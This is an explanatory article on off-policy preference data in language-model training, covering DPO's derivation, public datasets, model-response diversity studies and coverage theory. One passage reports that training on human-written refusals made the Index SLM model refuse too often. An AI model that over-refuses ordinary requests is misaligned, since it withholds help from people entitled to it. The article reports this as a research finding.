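# Off-policy preference data for language models: diversity, mismatch and when it helps

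## What is off-policy preference data?

Preference learning is a stage in training large language models. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually trains it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference learning normally comes next. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label on each pair for which response is better. These labels are useful because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

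A pair of responses is on-policy data if the model in training, or a recent checkpoint (saved version) of it, wrote them, and off-policy data if another model, a person or a much older checkpoint did. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. There, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

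### From a prompt to a training step

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a short apology, an explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeler chooses the polite response. The labeler can be a person, a language model acting as judge, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) or, in mathematics, a program that checks the final answer. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn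 from the comparison.

Learning from the label requires an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good $y$ is as an answer to $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so two equally good responses each win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time.

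Nobody observes $r$ directly. The older approach fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policy to score well on it without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

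Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

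Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards responses with a high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so in practice nobody can compute it. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label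 that contains no reward model at all. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded labels probable under that formula. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write it. The DPO loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

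In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the polite email advice and −3 for the rude advice. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the polite response, and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rude one. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss for this pair is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. When training began, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69, so the loss has fallen.

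The next training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start, so a pair has less effect once the policy ranks it correctly. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, although the policy would then be less likely than at the start to write either response.

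This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the two emails, because DPO needs only the probabilities that two models assign to them, and a language model assigns a probability to any text. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this as one of DPO's advantages in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The original objective averages over responses that the policy generates, whereas DPO averages over a dataset. How well the dataset substitutes for those responses depends on its coverage, meaning how well it includes the responses that a good policy, or the trained one, would give.

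### Who wrote the responses, and when the labels arrived

It is useful to distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", although people often use them interchangeably. On-policy and off-policy describe who wrote the responses. Online and offline describe whether the labels arrive during training or before it starts. Either kind of response can be labeled at either time, which gives four combinations.

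- On-policy and online: in online AI feedback, a method that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current model writes two responses at each training step and another language model immediately picks the better one.
- On-policy and offline: in the basic DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model, collect human labels, and only then begin to train.
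- Off-policy and offline: UltraFeedback is an open dataset in which a pool of other models answered each prompt and GPT-4 rated the answers. A developer can download it and train a model that did not exist when its makers collected the data.
- Off-policy and online: this combination is possible but relatively rare, according to Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The nearest example is a system that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty open-weight models answer each prompt, and a reward model picks two of the answers for a judge to compare. Each batch of labels updates the reward model before it picks the next pairs.

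The last example is an imperfect fit because the labels arrive while the reward model is being trained. But the policy trains afterwards on the finished dataset, so the data are offline for the policy.

Published comparisons do not always separate "online" from "on-policy". *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compares two versions of an algorithm with the same loss function. The online version trains on responses from the current policy, and the offline version trains on responses from a fixed dataset, so "online" in its results also means on-policy. Both versions rely on the same original preference labels, because the online version uses a preference model fitted to those labels to judge responses. *BPO* (2024) warns that online learning is not the same as on-policy learning, but it defines "online" by whether intermediate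 versions of the model supplied the samples, so its definition also depends on which model wrote the responses.

Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of online and offline. They note that some researchers call training against a fixed reward model offline, even when the policy writes new responses at every step, because they think an unchanging reward model cannot replace real feedback. The distinction used here is close to the one in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where on-policy and off-policy refer only to where the training responses came from. When a paper reports that online training beat offline training, it helps to check whether the experiment changed when the responses were labelled, where they came from, or both.

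### A matter of degree

"Off-policy" is also less of a yes-or-no property than the term suggests. For a model partway through preference learning, the possible authors of a response run roughly from near to far:

1. the current model
2. the SFT checkpoint from which the run started
3. an older checkpoint, from before the last stages of training
4. a related model, such as a larger one from the same family
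5. an unrelated model
6. a person

They are ordered by how probable their responses typically are under the policy. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so small differences build up quickly. Suppose a policy gives the tokens of its own responses a typical probability of 0.7, and the tokens of another model's responses 0.5. A 200-token response of its own is then about 10²⁹ times as probable as one of the same length from the other model. The order doesn't always hold. A policy that learned by imitating an unrelated model's answers may well assign that model's text a higher probability than the text of its own early checkpoints.

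Lanchantin and colleagues tested part of this scale by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO on responses from a copy of the same model. They varied the number of training steps, $s$, between refreshes of that copy. At $s = 1$ every response comes from the current model, and at $s = \infty$ every response comes from the starting checkpoint. Before this training, the model scored 47.4% on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 53.7% after training with no refreshes, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps, and 58.7% with a refresh at every step. The last two scores are within the margin of error of each other, so on this task responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones, while responses from the starting checkpoint were clearly worse. This result may not carry over to other tasks. On open-ended instructions, with different training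 settings, they found $s = 100$ too unstable to use. All of the responses also came from some version of the model itself, so the experiment covers only the part of the scale closest to on-policy data.

Definitions of off-policy data vary in strictness. Gao and colleagues use a strict one, under which samples from the initial model become off-policy as soon as training changes the model. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise treats data from past policies as off-policy. Lambert describes a looser usage, common in work on preference data, in which "on-policy" covers responses from the current family of models, including the SFT checkpoint. He reports an even looser sense for Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, whose preference data were called on-policy because they included some responses from the model being trained, mixed with responses from a larger pool of models.

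Some authors therefore call the basic DPO recipe on-policy, while others call it off-policy after the first update. The second, stricter usage is correct in reinforcement learning. For a fixed dataset, however, it groups a model's own recent samples with text from unrelated sources, and most experiments on off-policy preference data try to measure the difference between the two. It seems more useful to count samples from the SFT checkpoint as on-policy for a run that starts there, because the trained model is identical to the checkpoint at the first step and the penalty $\beta$ discourages it from moving far away afterwards. Researchers have not agreed on how old a checkpoint can be before its samples stop counting as on-policy.

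### Diversity of what?

Developers use off-policy data partly because they are easy to get (many preference datasets are free to download) and partly because they are supposed to be more diverse. "Diverse" can refer to the prompts, the responses or the people who judge them.

Prompt diversity is the range of topics and tasks in the data. SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, is diverse by design, with questions from 18 subject areas. A developer can widen this range regardless of where the responses come from.

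Response diversity is how much the responses to a single prompt differ from each other. A pool of other models mainly adds this kind of diversity, and most arguments for off-policy data rely on it. Melikidze and colleagues draw their thirty models from 12 families. To make the answers vary more, they also instruct each model to emphasize helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. A large pool does not guarantee varied training pairs, because DPO uses only two responses per prompt and the rule for selecting them can discard much of the pool's variety.

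The third kind concerns annotators' values. Labelers in one country may find the polite email advice appropriately respectful, while labelers elsewhere find it stiff. Adding more models to the pool doesn't represent that disagreement. The standard Bradley-Terry model can't represent it either, because it assumes a single reward function for everyone, so a lasting difference in values looks the same as random noise in the labels. Research on "pluralistic alignment" addresses this problem, which is largely separate from the question of who wrote the responses.

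### The length-controlled win rate

Many experiments on preference data report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, has a language model judge the answers to about 800 instructions. Such judges tend to favor long answers, so a model can raise its score just by writing more. The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this by estimating how often the trained model would have won if the two answers had been equally long. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs.

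The LC win rate corrects for length, but it still depends on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues scored the same models with two versions of GPT-4. Their online DPO model had an LC win rate of 83.1% with the older version and a little over 60% with the newer one, while offline DPO had 53.2% and just under 40%. Online DPO scored higher with both judges, but its lead fell from about 30 points to fewer than 25. LC win rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same judge.

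The win rate also has a more basic weakness, because it measures how often the judge picks a model's responses in general conversation, and a model can improve at that while getting worse at other tasks. In the same experiments, training only on chat prompts roughly doubled the LC win rate but cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

GPT-4 is known to prefer text that resembles its own output. Lambert notes that this makes the chosen responses in synthetic datasets slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. If a policy is trained on such off-policy data and a GPT-4 model also judges the test, part of the measured gain may come from the policy learning a style the judge favors. Correcting for length does not remove this effect.

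## Why is it easier to collect, and how diverse is it?

A short passage in the survey by Gao and colleagues gives the usual argument for off-policy data, which is that collecting preference data separately from training is easier, produces a more diverse dataset and often improves what the model learns. They support the first claim by noting that many open preference datasets already exist, but they cite no experiment for the other two. The claim about diversity also can't be true of everything they count as off-policy, because they include samples from the initial model, which all come from that one model.

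### The cost of fresh responses

On-policy data go out of date as the model changes. A developer who wants to stay on-policy has to sample responses from the latest checkpoint, label them, train on them, and repeat with the new checkpoint.

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how this works with human labelers. The developer usually hires a data vendor, and a typical contract runs for six weeks, with one batch of labels each week. The team uses the early weeks mostly to calibrate the instructions and expects to throw out more of that data. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A small contract costs about $500,000. The training code and evaluations have to be ready before the first batch arrives, or the team can't tell the vendor what to change in time. Vendors also book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, so a developer whose training run slips can't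 easily postpone the labeling. Some teams end up paying for comparisons between responses from a model they no longer have confidence in. Large projects repeat the cycle many times, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection.

Most of that money pays for human judgment, though, and people also charge for comparing other models' responses. If a language model or reward model does the labeling, the main expense of on-policy data is the computing time needed to generate responses, which can still be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a final training stage that uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO and has the model write new responses throughout. A typical full-scale experiment needed at least eight machines generating text for every machine that trained on it. Those responses could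 be as long as 32,000 tokens, so ordinary chat answers would take much less computing time.

The main saving from off-policy data comes from reuse, because one group pays for the responses and labels and everyone else can download them. When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues remarked that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets than generate samples and gather preferences themselves. The UltraFeedback dataset came out in October 2023, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) still uses its 61,135 pairs in some experiments.

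A developer can also check a finished dataset before training, remove any test questions from it, and train several models on exactly the same pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows why this is useful. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. When its developers first trained it with DPO on a dataset published with Olmo 3, its benchmark accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a conventional model, so they looked for the problem in the training setup. After they switched off two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's experts, DPO improved its responses without damaging its reasoning.

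### How UltraFeedback was built

Many later datasets follow the procedure that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, worked out:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Some test whether a model is truthful, and others come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.
2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17.
3. They gave each model an extra instruction that emphasized a principle such as honesty or helpfulness, and then recorded its answer.
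4. They showed GPT-4 all four answers at once. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following written standards, and gave its reasons.

The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model. If one family had always given the best answers, a policy could have learned to copy that family's style instead of whatever made the answers good. With both weak and strong versions included, the same style appears in both preferred and rejected answers.

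This produced about 256,000 scored responses, but DPO trains on pairs. The usual way to make them is to average each response's four scores, take the top response as chosen, and pick one of the other three at random as rejected, so half of the responses are not used in training. The responses are also less diverse than you might expect from 17 models, because ten of the models belong to the LLaMA family and produce, on average, more than two of the four answers to each prompt.

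Using the discarded responses doesn't seem to help much. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on its earlier open recipe, describes a test that expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming extra pairs from the same four answers to each prompt. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores on a few benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell slightly. Adding new prompts did improve results, which suggests that after the first pair, a new prompt helps more than another comparison on an old one. The extra pairs came from the same 17 models, so this experiment can't show whether a wider pool of models would have been better.

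### Datasets with human labels

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who compared them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A few early language models | 115 people | About 170,000 comparisons |
| SHP | People on online forums | Forum users | 385,000 preferences |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 | About 64,000 prompts with four responses each |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 other models | More than 6,400 people | 40,476 comparisons |

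HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, consists of conversations in which a person chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. It is large, but its responses now look dated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rates HH-RLHF's quality and diversity as poor because it draws on a few weak models and mostly simple prompts, all in English. SHP is at the off-policy extreme because people wrote every response. Gao and colleagues suggest that it complements HH-RLHF for this reason.

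HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a more recent attempt to get high-quality human labels. Two different models answer each prompt, and three to five people compare the answers. Labelers for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. The prompts cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. This kind of data is off-policy for nearly everyone who uses it, and although it is easy to download, it was clearly hard to make.

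To control quality, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most on each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. They reasoned that such tasks were too subjective or that labelers had missed something. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also reduces diversity by removing some prompts on which people really want different answers.

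### What the providers allow

Contracts and terms of use also limit what goes into a dataset. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can rule out datasets with GPT-4 labels, such as UltraFeedback, for some commercial purposes. They therefore chose only models with permissive licenses, and signed an agreement with Mistral to publish responses from two of its models. Many of their prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, so they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in those conversations with text from their own pool.

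A pool that follows these rules leaves out many of the strongest commercial models. A restricted judge is easier to replace than those models. The Tülu team compared DPO models trained on labels from five different judges for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge and 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public.

Lambert notes that vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the human data they buy. This is one reason why few large human datasets are open and why new teams often use AI labels instead.

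### What recent open recipes use

Large commercial developers publish little about their preference data, so most evidence about current practice comes from open models. The recipes for these open models vary a lot in how many models they use and why.

Tülu 3 follows the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models and GPT-4o as judge. Its pool has 22 models, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). The 8-billion-parameter version trained on about 271,000 pairs. Among the pairs built from prompts already used in SFT, about 97,000 were entirely off-policy, and about 19,000 were half on-policy, with one response from the Tülu SFT model and one from another model. In a separate test on one set of prompts, adding half-on-policy pairs gave a better average result than using only other models' responses. Tülu 3 is therefore weak evidence for relying completely on other models.

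The Tülu team's comparison with UltraFeedback also suggests a limit of reuse. Their own data mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect the gap was wider for the larger model because most of the models that generated UltraFeedback's responses were weaker than the one they were training. The mixes also differed in size and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. But any downloaded dataset could plausibly have this problem, since its responses stay the same while new models improve.

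Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. For Think, Ai2 dropped the large pool. On each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the rejected response came from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. The team assumed the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared them. According to the report, Ai2 used this approach, called delta learning, because too few open models published their reasoning to form a diverse pool. Many more models were available for Instruct, and *Olmo 3* reports that adding judged pairs from a varied pool brought further gains. Such pairs make up about half of the 260,000 used for Instruct.

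Other developers also use the two-model approach. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, used it before Olmo 3. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a dataset of about one billion tokens, inspired by SmolLM3's, whose responses also come only from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Data like these are off-policy but have very little diversity of sources.

*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) returns to a large pool of models. Its developers kept the prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct dataset, discarded the responses and labels, and generated new responses with 24 models of 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on these data and then with online DPO, but used only online DPO for the 8-billion-parameter version. *Thomson* (2026) follows a similar order for a research agent, using off-policy pairs as a "warm start" to familiarize the model with its search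 tools before reinforcement learning.

The team behind Index SLM, a small model from July 2026, decided against using human-written refusals of unsafe requests, to which its SFT model assigned a very low probability. According to *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), training on these refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, while training on refusals it had written itself caused neither problem.

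None of these recipes tests the diversity of the pool on its own. The Apertus developers also say they chose their 24 models to get a wide range of response quality, which is different from a wide range of ideas or approaches. A pool with a very small model and a very large one will contain both good and bad answers, but it may not contain many different good ones.

### Do different models give different answers?

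In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how alike models' answers are on 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of more than 70 models and analyzed 25 of the models in detail. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The similarity is 1 when two answers have the same embedding and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

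Answers from a single model were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 between answers to the same prompt in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with the average for each pair of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity if their training is similar. They could not determine the cause of the similarity, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on output from each other's models.

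Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same prompt are a better comparison, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when they make different points. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 43 of the original models. They found pairs that answered the same prompt with clearly different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the ideas were identified. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers had different ideas.

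Some of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them used a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Neither study includes human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether models are more repetitive than people.

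There are two more reasons to be careful when applying these results to preference data. Jiang and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the strongest or largest models from each major family, whereas preference pools deliberately include weak ones. Embeddings are also a poor measure of quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can have almost identical embeddings even when an error makes one of them wrong, and that pair could be very useful for training. The studies are most relevant to open-ended tasks, where people hope a pool will supply several different good answers.

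### Diversity of values

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found stronger evidence of sameness in the values that answers express. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. Most of the responses were written by models and curated by hand to reflect opposing values: traditional against secular, and economic and physical security against self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

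Labelers can only choose from the responses they are shown, so a lack of variety in those responses limits what a dataset can teach. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses contained even one that leaned traditional. Adding more models may not fix this, because it only helps if some of them behave differently from the rest. If every response has a 4% chance of leaning traditional, the chance that at least one of four does so is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%, whether the four come from one model or from four different models.

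As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four responses together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets of four responses that included a traditional one rose from 15% to 60%.

They then tested whether this made a difference to training. They built three datasets using the prompts from PRISM, an open dataset with responses from 21 models. The first kept the original responses, the second had ordinary samples from a single Llama model, and the third had negatively correlated responses that the same Llama model wrote under the new instruction. A GPT-4o judge labeled each dataset according to a particular value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those labels with DPO and other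 methods. Models trained on the responses from 21 models beat the same models before training only about half the time, no real improvement on using ordinary samples from one model. Models trained on the negatively correlated responses won about 70% to 90% of the time.

The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the exact win rates depend on how it interprets each value. But all three versions of the data used this judge, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. The experiment covers only a few broad values, and a pool of 21 models may vary much more in other ways, such as how well they write code.

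A developer could also get varied responses from the policy itself by giving it a special instruction, which weakens the link between diversity and off-policy data. These responses would not be fully on-policy in the ordinary sense, however, because the policy might give some of them a very low probability without that instruction. Widening the range of responses, whether by using other models or by instructing the policy, tends to bring in text that the policy would rarely write by itself.

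## Why does it matter which responses the data cover?

A policy learns how good a response is from comparisons that involve that response or a similar one. If the data leave out the responses that a good policy would give, accurate labels on other responses may not help much. Theorists measure how well the data cover those responses with a coverage coefficient, which some papers call a concentrability coefficient.

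### The coverage coefficient

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the data writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{good}}$ be a policy that the developer would be happy to end up with. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This maximum ratio equals 1 if the source and the good policy are identical, and it is large if the good policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses a condition of this kind and keeps the source of the data separate from the reference model, as off-policy data require. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) averages the ratio over the policy's responses instead of taking the maximum, so one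 rare response has less influence on the result.

The ratio limits how much the error can grow between the data and the good policy's responses. Suppose a learned reward estimate has an average squared error of 0.01 on the data. Each response is at most $C$ times as likely under the good policy as in the data, so the average squared error on the good policy's responses is at most $0.01 \times C$.

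Suppose a good policy gives one response a probability of 0.6, and a single source gives it 0.01. The ratio is 60, so an error of 0.01 on the data could be as large as 0.6 on the good policy's responses. If the data instead come equally from four sources that give the response probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60, the average is 0.16 and the ratio falls to 3.75 (assuming no other response has a larger one). The response then appears in about 29% of randomly drawn pairs, up from 2%.

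The fourth source alone would have been even better, with a ratio of 1, but a developer often doesn't know in advance which source is best. Pooling protects against picking a poor one. A mixture of $k$ sources gives every response at least $1/k$ of the probability that any one of them gives it, so its coverage coefficient is at most $k$ times that of the best source. But pooling helps only if the sources differ. If all four sources gave the response a probability of 0.01, the ratio would still be 60, so it matters how similar different models' answers are.

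Pooling leaves fewer responses that resemble what the current model writes. If the first of the four sources is the model in training, the pool contains only 2,500 of its responses, compared with 10,000 in a fully on-policy dataset, so it has fewer examples of its own mistakes to learn from. If the pool doesn't include the model at all, as with most uses of UltraFeedback, there may be almost no examples of the mistakes it makes.

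### What DPO leaves undetermined

Poor coverage is a particular problem for DPO because its loss contains only differences between responses that someone compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data compare only A and B, and A wins 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO fits these labels perfectly if the policy is four times as likely to write A as B. Many policies meet that condition, including these two:

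| | A | B | C | KL distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | about 0.17 |
| Second policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | about 1.78 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss, and so does every other policy that keeps the four-to-one ratio, whatever probability it gives to C. But under DPO's formula for the reward, the first policy implies that C would beat A about 38% of the time, and the second implies about 98%. We can't tell from the data which is right, because nobody compared C with anything.

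The original objective would distinguish between them, because its KL penalty covers all the responses the policy generates. In DPO, $\beta$ affects only the compared responses, so the loss doesn't stop the policy from moving most of its probability to C.

Even data that include every response may not be enough. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, and the data compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups. DPO could then learn how to rank the responses within each group, but not how to divide probability between the groups. This is a reason to measure coverage over pairs, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) does with a coefficient for two policies at a time.

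### Global and partial coverage

The example with three responses contains most of the idea behind a theorem from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. It compares two families of methods that start from the same labeled pairs. Offline contrastive methods, such as DPO, use the pairs directly, while online reinforcement learning (RL) is the older approach with a separate reward model, which scores the policy's own responses. The theorem uses two coverage conditions:

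- Global coverage requires $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \le C_{\text{global}}$ for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt and response.
- Partial coverage requires the same ratio to be at most $C_{\text{partial}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model.

The reference model is in the denominator because the theorem assumes that the responses were sampled from it. The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward, and that the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. For online RL, the theorem also assumes that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$.

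Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the original objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. Song and colleagues prove that:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

DPO provably needs global coverage. Without it, some policy satisfies all of DPO's assumptions and still has $J = -\infty$.

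The proof of this negative result again uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference model. If we start from the best policy and slightly lower the probabilities of the first two responses, the implied rewards become a little too low but stay within the allowed error. The probability taken from those two responses must go to the third, which makes the KL distance from the reference model infinite.

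Online RL avoids this outcome because its solution only reweights the reference model's probabilities according to the reward model's scores. If those scores are bounded by $R'$, each probability can change only by a bounded factor. The KL distance from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\beta$, and a response that the reference model never writes still has probability zero. The data therefore only need to cover policies within that distance.

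It is less clear how much we can learn from this theorem about real language models. A language model gives every string some positive probability, so global coverage always technically holds, but the constant $C_{\text{global}}$ is too large to be useful. It is at least the number of possible responses, because one possible policy always generates the response that the reference model is least likely to generate. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as Zeng and colleagues note, which allows about $10^{1021}$ responses of 200 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that DPO lacks a useful guarantee, but not that training will fail.

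The constant for online RL can also be large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL distance can reach 20, and a policy that far from the reference model may give some responses hundreds of millions of times their reference probability.

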